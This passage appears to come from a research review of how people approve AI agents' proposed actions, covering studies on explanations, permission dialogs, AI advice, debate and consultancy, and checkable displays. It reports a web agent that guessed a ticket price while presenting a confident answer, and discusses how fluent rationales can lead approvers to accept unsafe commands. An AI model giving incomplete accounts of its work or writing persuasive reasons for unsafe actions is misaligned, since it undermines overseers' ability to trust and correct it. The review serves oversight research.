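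*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) let users correct a query by rewriting the faulty step in its explanation. The researchers also simulated a perfect user, who always found the faulty step and described the correction accurately. Real users produced fewer correct queries than the simulated one, so even with a faithful explanation, people made some mistakes in finding or correcting the faulty step.

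*SQLucid* (2024) combined editable steps with intermediate results and highlighted the data that each step referred to. It generated its explanations with fixed rules. Thirty university students used SQLucid, a version of DIY, and MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions about the query. They had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight tasks. With each tool, about half of the initial queries were wrong. Of the queries that participants considered finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP.

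The researchers conclude that SQLucid narrowed the gap between novices and experts. Their averages don't support that very well:

| Experience with SQL | Correct tasks with MISP | With DIY | With SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 people) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Basic (10 people) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent (5 people) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

SQLucid helped everyone, but the gap between people with no experience and fluent users was about half a task with each tool. Experience may have mattered little because participants worked mainly with words and menus instead of writing SQL.

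A smaller experiment with eight people tested SQLucid with some of its features removed. With only the text steps, 81.6% of finished queries were correct, compared with 84.3% when participants also had the highlighting and intermediate results. Participants finished more tasks and felt more confident with the extra features. The text and the ability to edit it therefore account for most of the accuracy in this setting, although eight people are too few to establish how much sample data adds.

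*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no clear benefit from explanations. Its 26 participants tried to repair queries that language models had got wrong. They fixed 55% by editing the SQL directly, 56% with a version of the DIY tool, 60% with a diagram of the query and 53% with a chatbot. The differences were not statistically significant.

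One reason may be that repairing a query is harder than noticing that it is wrong. Most participants thought DIY's steps helped them identify errors, but half thought the tool wasn't useful for fixing them. Its menus let users replace one part of a query with another but not add or remove a clause. An approver only has to notice the error and refuse, so the repair results may understate how much an explanation could help an approver. But Ning and colleagues' participants saw only faulty queries, while an approver usually has no particular reason to suspect the next request.

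All of these experiments also concern queries that only retrieve data. The 2023 system for editable steps, for instance, did not cover commands that change records.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a different use for a translation. Its spreadsheet system turns the action it has taken back into a sentence, phrased to show the user what kinds of instruction it can act on. For the Adam query, it might produce "Count the authors whose name contains 'Adam'." The user could then change "contains" to "starts with" and resubmit it. Unlike "Counts the authors named Adam", this sentence would show both the condition and how to correct it.

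### Who needs a translation

People with less experience use explanations more. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, novices used DIY on 86% of the queries where it was available, and experts used it on 53%. One expert called the step-by-step display redundant because most errors were obvious at first glance.

Explanations can also slow people down. On easy queries, successful repairs took an average of 32 seconds by direct editing and 56 seconds with DIY. This comparison probably exaggerates the delay. The researchers counted a task as direct editing if participants ignored a tool, so the direct-editing group may have included many of the queries with obvious errors.

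Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested people who could read the code. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked them to judge whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a statement about a program is true. Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary language.

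Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. If incorrect assertions stand in for unsafe proposals, those figures give a d′ of about 0.6 (weak discrimination) and a criterion of about 0.3 (a leaning towards acceptance). Neither years of experience nor Python skill predicted who did better.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1, but the incorrect assertion would have required two. Only 10% of participants spotted the error, though trying those lists would have exposed it. Kaufman and colleagues later asked ten more people to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these people judged an assertion wrong, they used an example like this, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had.

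Comments didn't improve programmers' accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Participants took about 115 seconds with an exact comment and 94 without one. Incomplete comments led to lower accuracy than exact ones. Comments might still help someone who can't read the assertion, since that person would otherwise have no way to judge it.

Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants all knew SQL, too. Those who used the AI tool answered 46% of 12 questions correctly, while those who wrote their own queries took longer but answered 64% correctly. The difference in accuracy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the AI tool kept timing out. The people who submitted the faulty Adam query all knew enough SQL to read its condition, but they missed the error.

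### Whether feeling sure means being right

The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, rating their confidence at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Incomplete comments raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment, although their accuracy was, if anything, lower.

Ipeirotis and Zheng found a similar problem in recordings of participants thinking aloud. Satisfied remarks didn't reliably indicate a correct answer, but confusion was more informative. Among people using the AI tool, 31% of answers were correct on tasks where they had voiced confusion, compared with 67% on the others. Only four people using the tool had usable recordings, so this is a hint at most. If it holds up, approvers should take their confusion seriously and not rely on feeling satisfied.

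People may rate an explanation as clear even if it doesn't help them. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers found error messages more readable and less demanding after a language model had rewritten them. But the researchers warn against judging such messages by readability or preference alone, because a message that feels clearer may not help anyone fix the program.

People seem able to judge how well they know code they have worked on. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to complete one small programming task alone and another with a language model. Participants rated their understanding of both programs, then searched for planted errors in those two and in a third they had never seen.

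| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

In the study by Oertel and colleagues, each additional point of self-rated understanding, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 20% less time per error found. This differs from what Kaufman and colleagues found, perhaps because the questions differed. Oertel and colleagues asked people how well they understood a whole program they had just spent time producing, while Kaufman and colleagues asked how sure they were of a single verdict on unfamiliar code.

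An approver who hasn't followed the agent's work is closer to the position of people reading the unseen program. Oertel and colleagues didn't collect ratings for that program, so their study can't show whether people's self-knowledge extends to it. People were worst at finding errors in the unseen program, even though they knew the errors were there and spent twice as long looking.

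## Whether a fluent rationale raises approval without improving judgment

Comments in ordinary language did not make Kaufman and colleagues' programmers any better at judging assertions, and incomplete comments left them slightly more confident. A rationale in an approval request would do more harm than that if it also made people readier to say yes. The worry can be written as an argument:

1. Adding a reason to a request makes people more likely to accept it.
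2. It does so for bad proposals about as much as for good ones.
3. Agents can write good-sounding reasons for both.
4. The approver often has little else to judge by.

If all of this is true, agents' rationales raise the unsafe approval rate and don't change sensitivity. "The new build needs 4 GB and the disk has 1 GB free" is an equally good reason for `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` whether the variable is set to the build folder or empty. Someone who approves more readily after reading it will do so in both cases.

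The argument depends on the claims about agents and approvers as well as the claims about reasons. If agents could write convincing reasons only for safe proposals, a convincing reason would be evidence of safety, and approvers would be right to let it sway them. If approvers could easily see what the command would delete, it would hardly matter how convincing the agent's reasons were.

### Whether any reason will do

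The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

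| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, until agreeing takes some effort. Clicking "allow" takes almost no effort, and any harm comes later, so an approval request seems more like the small favour.

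The famous result rests on a difference of five people, though, and an experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions. In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman puts the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The difference between its effects on small and large favours is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19. He argues that data this noisy can't support the confident use that business books have made of the claim, though he doesn't say the claim is false.

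A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), did not reproduce the pattern. In one study, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is probably right, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to what a particular approver will do.

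Phone permissions are a closer comparison, because software asks for access and a person allows or denies it. Tan and colleagues tested developers' explanations for such requests in 2014. According to a summary by Xu, in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, participants approved 74% of requests that came with an explanation and 66% of those without one. Participants also saw a request from an invented party-planning app, with one of 14 explanations. They rated some explanations higher than others, but the approval rate did not differ significantly between them.

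A much larger experiment found that none of the reasons it tested had a detectable effect on whether people allowed access to their location. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 Android users in the United States location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app. The requests came with no reason, an informative one, an admission that the app would use the data for advertising, or the nearly empty "Your location is needed for app functionality." Afterwards, only 32% could pick out the last reason they had seen from six options, one of which was "I don't know". Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but even among the people who chose correctly, the reason made no detectable difference.

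The contrast with the 2014 result is hard to explain, and timing doesn't seem to account for it. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, had 473 people use mock-up apps and found that explanations raised the share of permissions they granted, more so when the app asked at launch than when it asked in the middle of a task. Berke and Johnson told participants to imagine using each app for the first time, which should have made an effect more likely. Perhaps people have stopped reading these dialogs. If the difference in timing carries over to agents, rationales would have a weaker effect, since agents usually ask in the middle of a task.

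Some wordings raise approval more than others. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) collected 3,840 permission decisions from 960 people and varied individual parts of the explanation. People felt better informed when told what the permission was for, such as scanning documents, than when told the app needed it "to work correctly", but the share who granted it did not rise significantly. An assurance that the app would not collect or transfer personal data raised the odds of granting by 43%. Added to the plainest wording, it would raise a typical participant's chance of granting from about 64% to 72%.

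Participants could not check that assurance, which resembles an agent's "this is safe because the next build will recreate the files". Even a pointer to a privacy policy on the company's website made people feel slightly better informed, although it gave them no information about the request. So people can agree with "I had enough information to decide" even when the display gave them none.

Experiments on empty explanations from AI systems are small or have mixed results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small for three groups, and the result is about trust rather than decisions.

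*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people followed an AI more often when it gave explanations, even if these contained random content. In the paper's own pilot study, people decided whether to approve loans. One group saw how much weight the AI gave to each kind of information, such as income or credit score. These weights described the model as a whole, not the individual applicant. This group followed wrong advice 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people who saw no explanation.

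Giving a reason seems to raise acceptance in many settings, typically by a few percentage points rather than the 33 found in the copying machine study. The evidence that any reason will have this effect is much weaker.

### Whether reasons help bad proposals as much as good ones

The phone experiments can't show whether a fluent rationale raises approval without improving judgment, because the researchers had not marked any request as the wrong one to accept. The closest was the wallpaper app's request for location access, which 57% of participants granted even though the app had no real need for it.

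In experiments on AI advice, an AI recommends an answer to a question that has right and wrong answers, and a person decides whether to adopt it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable and to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each might catch the other's errors.

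People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. But adding an explanation to the AI's answer and confidence did not raise accuracy any further. It made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues had foreseen this danger and also tried an adaptive version, which explained the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure and only the most likely one otherwise. That did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence display either.

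These results fit the worry closely, but the explanations were less fluent than today's, such as the highlighted words that accompanied the reviews. More recently, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested prose explanations from a language model. It asked 240 people with some experience of used cars whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable. Three automotive experts had supplied the right answers. Participants saw the photographs, the car's details and a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right in exactly 75% of the advertisements the researchers selected. Half of the participants also saw the model's explanations.

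The last two rows of the table apply the formulas for sensitivity and the criterion, with wrong advice in the place of unsafe proposals.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Criterion, c | 0.39 | 0.49 |

People with explanations followed significantly more of the correct advice. They also overrode slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference was not significant. Taken at face value, these results show that explanations increased acceptance of good advice more than bad, contrary to the concern that they raise approval without improving judgment. The share of correct decisions rose from about 62% to 65%.

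Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The increase in how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the figures for wrong advice are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of overriding wrong advice runs from a 31% fall to a 20% rise. Sensitivity appears to improve by 0.08, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, even on the generous assumption that all 3,840 decisions were independent. The results are therefore compatible with either a small gain in judgment or no gain.

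Accuracy could rise without any gain in judgment because the AI was usually right. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at a single car would have scored 75%, better than the average in any group. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate the two sources of improvement. They compare a person's score with three others:

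- the best score available from always following the AI or always following one's own judgment
- the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the evidence
- the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does when the two disagree

Suppose those three scores are 75, 85 and 81, and the person scores 67. The ideal decision-maker gains 10 points over the simple policy, and Guo and colleagues use that gain as their unit. The person loses (85 − 81)/10, or 0.4 units, by following the AI too often or too rarely, and (81 − 67)/10, or 1.4 units, by following it on the wrong occasions. An explanation that only made this person follow the AI more often could recover at most the 0.4 units. For an approver, even that would be worthwhile if unsafe actions were rare and easy to undo.

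In their pilot with 121 people, Jakubik and colleagues found a tendency in the other direction. A third group saw how much money the AI expected the lender to gain or lose under each decision, which gave them a specific reason for the advice. This group followed wrong advice 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for people who saw no explanation. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, and overall accuracy barely changed. The increase for wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so this is only weak evidence that a rationale raises approval without improving judgment.

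Earlier research is divided too. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further on average. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors. But in work by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations that listed the most important features led people to follow more of the correct advice while still overriding at least as much of the wrong advice, much as in the used-car experiment. In another experiment they review, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

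That last finding suggests that a rationale might improve judgment when bad proposals tend to come with visibly bad reasons. For example, if an agent wrote "I'm deleting the build folder because the disk has plenty of space", the reviewer could see that the reason doesn't support the deletion.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides stronger evidence that reasons can help, at least when the system chooses them to suit the reader. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

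In later experiments, people with low trust in the AI saw reasons in favour of its answer, and people with high trust saw reasons it might be wrong. This cut the combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice by up to 38%. The method would be harder to use with an agent, because an approver seldom finds out immediately whether approving was right, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour alone. Agents' rationales also tend to leave out the reasons against an action, which overly trusting approvers need most.

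### When the adviser argues for the wrong answer

How much a convincing reason should reassure an approver depends on how often unsafe proposals come with one. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is unsafe, and an agent writes a convincing reason for 95% of its safe proposals. If it writes one for only 20% of its unsafe proposals, a proposal with a convincing reason has about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, down from 1%. If it writes one for 90% of its unsafe proposals, that chance is still about 0.95%, so the approver has learned almost nothing about whether the proposal is safe.

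Researchers studying how people could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems have tested a similar question. In a set-up called consultancy, an adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and a judge with less information decides whether to believe it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the same kind of judge.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about long stories they could not read. Human advisers had the full text and could show the judge short quotations from it. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. In debate, two advisers argued for opposing answers. Judges reached the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. A comparison with AI advisers gave some evidence that more skilled advisers make judges more accurate in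 debate but less accurate in consultancy. If that holds generally, rationales from a single agent will become less informative as agents get better at writing them.

An approval request with one rationale is a short consultancy, and in some ways it is harder to judge. The approver usually can't question the agent at length, and the rationale may contain no quotation or other evidence to check. But the researchers told some advisers to argue for wrong answers, whereas an agent normally proposes the action it thinks is right, so its reasons should accompany good proposals far more often than bad ones.

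Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, partly addressed that objection by letting the advisers choose which answer to defend. The wrong answer still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. The judges were weaker language models, not people, so the result is weak evidence of how often a human approver would be fooled.

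The consultancy results may not justify showing a second model's case for refusing beside the agent's case for approving, because the base rates differ. In the consultancies, the adviser was wrong half of the time. If 99 of an agent's 100 proposals are safe, a model that must always argue for refusal will argue for the wrong side 99 times. People might learn to ignore it, or refuse much useful work.

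Showing people second opinions that agree can make them less likely to reject wrong advice. Half of the participants in the used-car experiment saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the car's details. The researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model, but did not treat disagreement as a warning. An approver might likewise trust two models that agree because both read the same false line in a project's instructions.

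### What else the approver has to go on

Approvers usually have more to go on than the judges who could not read the story. They know what they asked the agent to do and often what kind of project they are working on. In Berke and Johnson's experiment, such background knowledge mattered far more than the stated reasons. Only 2.4% of participants refused to give their location to the ride-sharing app, while 16.9% refused the news app and 42.9% the wallpaper app. Among those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-sharing app their precise location, and 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. Participants could judge reasonably well without reading the reason because they understood what such apps are for.

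The same knowledge would help someone whose agent asked to email a customer list to a stranger. It helps much less with `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, where the purpose makes sense and the danger depends on the value of a variable. An approver who can't or doesn't read the command may understand only the agent's explanation.

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can't change what an ideal decision-maker would do if it is derived entirely from the facts of the case and the AI's answer, both of which the decision-maker already has. The used-car explanations were of this kind, since participants already had the photographs and details. Real people may still benefit from such an explanation, because it can direct them to a fact they had overlooked.

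An agent may know things that the approver has not seen, for example because it looked up `BUILD_DIR`, or listed the folder and noticed last month's release. "The folder also contains the only copy of the June release" would, if true, give even an ideal decision-maker new information. "The build needs more space" would add very little for someone who had just asked the agent to free up space. The two kinds of sentence can be equally fluent, but it matters a great deal whether a sentence gives approvers something they can easily check.

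### From cars and loans to approval requests

None of these experiments changed only the rationale in an agent's approval request. The permission studies asked people to allow or refuse something, as an agent's request does, but those decisions had no correct answers. The advice studies had correct answers, but a person who rejected advice about a car, for example, still had to give an answer. Refusing an agent's action holds up work the person asked for, so it feels harder than rejecting advice, even when the agent gives no rationale.

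Anthropic's paid testers also approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, while participants in the car experiment who saw no explanations followed the advice about two thirds of the time. The testers' higher rate leaves less room for a rationale to raise approval further. Explanations in the car experiment shifted the criterion for following advice by about 0.1 standard deviations. The same shift would raise the testers' unsafe approval rate to about 88.5%, assuming they saw no rationale in the first place. Anthropic has not said whether they did.

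Rationales could also have a larger effect than this. An agent writes its reason for one user and one task, and can refer to what the user said ten minutes earlier. In the car experiment, the explanations were arguments about mileage and paintwork, and the participants had no relationship with the adviser. An assurance of safety might have more effect than a reason, as it did for phone permissions. People who have watched an agent work well all morning may also resemble the doctors whose trust was high.

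A direct test would show everyone the same commands and the same structured preview. Some people would see no rationale, and others would see an empty one, a specific one or an assurance of safety. The unsafe proposals should come with rationales that agents actually wrote for them, because ones written by researchers might be more or less convincing. The test would also need safe proposals, to distinguish a change in how readily people approve proposals in general from a decline in their ability to tell safe ones from unsafe ones.

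Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 385 independent decisions on unsafe proposals for each version of the request to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe approval rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 3,900 per version to detect a rise from 86.4% to 88.5%. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command for each of 1,053 people, was probably too small to detect the smaller rise.

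## Explanations that people can check

Checking an agent's explanation takes time and most proposals are harmless, so it is often sensible for an approver to trust the explanation without checking it. A display can make checking quick enough to be worth doing, which is a different goal from making the explanation more convincing.

### When a check is worth the effort

Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check a claim instead of taking it on trust. Someone who wants to lose as little as possible should check a proposal when

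p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the proposal is unsafe, d is the chance that the check would reveal the danger, L is the loss if the unsafe action runs, and C is the verification cost. The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents.

To apply the inequality to `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` with invented numbers, suppose that the variable is empty in 1 of every 1,000 such requests and that running the command would then destroy 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work. The user needs five minutes to find out what the variable holds in the agent's own shell, and doing so reveals the danger 90% of the time. The check saves an expected 0.001 × 0.9 × 2,400 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes, so it isn't worth five. If the request already shows the resolved target, the same check takes about five seconds and is easily worth doing.

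The user could also refuse without checking. If a needless refusal costs 15 minutes, because the user has to free the space some other way, the expected costs are as follows:

| What the user does | Cost if 1 in 1,000 is unsafe | Cost if 1 in 100 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without checking | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Refuses without checking | About 15 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Checks for five minutes | 5.2 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
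| Checks for five seconds | 0.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

With the slow check, the best policy depends on how common unsafe requests are. Checking is better than blind approval when more than about 1 request in 430 is unsafe, so it is better at 1 in 100 but worse at 1 in 1,000. The quick check is best in both columns.

Users don't know p, and a rationale can change their estimate of it. If "The new build needs 4 GB and the disk has 1 GB free" persuades someone that the danger is only 1 in 10,000, the slow check seems worth 13 seconds of their time. They could check the free space faster than that, but a quick check helps only if its result would differ between safe and unsafe proposals. The disk is just as full whether or not the variable is empty, so d is zero for this danger.

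People also need to bear the loss from a wrong decision themselves to have a reason to check. Anthropic's paid testers stood to lose almost nothing, so they had little reason to check anything.

### Mazes with a highlighted path

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether effort and benefits affect people in this way. It reports five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the error.

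The first experiment varied the size of the maze. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the path made no clear difference to overreliance. On grids of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit, and they were more accurate overall. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too. Their explanation is that a small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, while following a drawn path through a large maze is much faster than solving it.

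The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second experiment, some people got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw it drawn on the maze, and did no better than people with no explanation. The words gave the same information as the drawing, but to check them, people had to trace each step on the grid.

In another experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors harder to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several percent. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

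These results show that overreliance isn't a fixed habit, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that exposed the error, while an agent's rationale for a bad deletion may contain no error at all. The blue path also required software that could detect the wall, and software that can detect an empty `BUILD_DIR` could block the command. Highlighting is more useful when software can find a fact but can't judge whether it's a problem, for example that the command would delete 80,000 files.

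### What makes an explanation checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They reviewed 29 published results and checked whether, in each one, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Together better than either alone |
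|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than either alone even when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld also already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had classified the explanations without knowing the results. The five successes also include the maze study.

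They illustrate the difference with two highlighted passages. An AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. Another AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are real and relevant, but they don't settle whether the review is positive. "The disk has 1 GB free" is like the praise for the special effects. "`BUILD_DIR` is `/home/ana/app/build`" is more like the sentence about Ulm, if software looked up the value in the agent's own shell.

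Whether a fact is enough to check an answer depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A path drawn to one exit proves that a route exists, but not that it is the shortest, so they expect people would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Similarly, the user can see from the size of the build folder how much space the deletion would free, but not whether the folder is the best thing to delete. To judge that, the user would need the request to list the alternatives, such as a 5 GB cache of packages that the computer could download again.

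A failed check can mislead too. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a folder because the disk is low on space. If the disk turns out to have plenty of space, the agent's reason is false, but deleting the folder may still be harmless. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. An approver who refuses every action with a faulty reason will refuse some good ones.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reports the model's real reasoning. A rationale that the model invented afterwards can help if it states facts that people can check, and even an accurate account of the reasoning can be useless without such facts. An explanation in an approval request can therefore be useful even though nobody can confirm from the request what led the model to propose the command. But checkable facts don't help an approver who lacks the knowledge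 to use them. For example, someone who doesn't know what a home folder is won't be alarmed to see one as the target.

Two later results support parts of Fok and Weld's argument. The used-car explanations couldn't establish a fair price, and they improved people's judgment slightly at most. Kaufman and colleagues' exact comments on assertions were accurate, but programmers still had to work out whether the assertion was right, and the programmers' accuracy didn't improve. Research on web agents shows a limit to the argument, since people can miss errors even when the evidence is one click away.

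### Reviewing a web agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser and records its plan, steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and worked with it until they had a result. Excluding runs that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the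 agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. In each, people could click an item to open screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A text with citations gave the answer and a short account of how the agent had reached it.
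- A list set out the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

Participants reviewed two wrong outputs and one correct output with each display, and could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information".

| Display | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Average time |
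|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People also judged correct outputs best with the list, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. But the evidence is thin. The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right judgments out of 23. Each display was tested on different tasks, and the list's may have been easier. One of the researchers also decided after the study had begun for which tasks to accept "insufficient information" as an answer. People took over two minutes longer with the list than with the other displays, partly because they went back to the full log more often to understand what the agent had done.

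For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step and screenshot. People caught errors faster with this interface than with the plain log, but they caught no more of them and were more confident when they missed one. Participants caught so few errors that the time saved could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which the researchers suspect made accuracy similar between the two interfaces.

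### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, half the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

The process was often reasonable. An agent can plan to look up each ticket price on the aquarium's website, multiply, and compare, but then guess one of the prices. The plan is the same whether the agent reads the price or guesses it, so a reader who asks "Would I have done it this way?" will say yes in both cases. A good plan is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer. The flowchart made the plan faster to review but left out the details that contained the errors, so in terms of the inequality, it reduced both the effort of checking and the chance of finding an error.

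An agent's rationale for a command has the same weakness, since it can be sensible whatever `BUILD_DIR` holds.

Hiding the process isn't a good solution either. Some participants found errors because they saw that the agent had skipped a step, and some felt lost when the list separated the facts from the order of events. But one participant valued the list for showing what the agent had failed to find, and felt that the other displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

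Evidence could also reassure people who hadn't examined it. Four participants in the second study accepted wrong answers partly because there was supporting evidence, and several didn't open every screenshot for a claim. In the third study, people often checked what was easiest, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They mentioned a reasonable process less often, but one participant accepted a result because the listed requirements and assumptions made sense, which is the same weak test people can apply to a flowchart.

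### How approving an action differs

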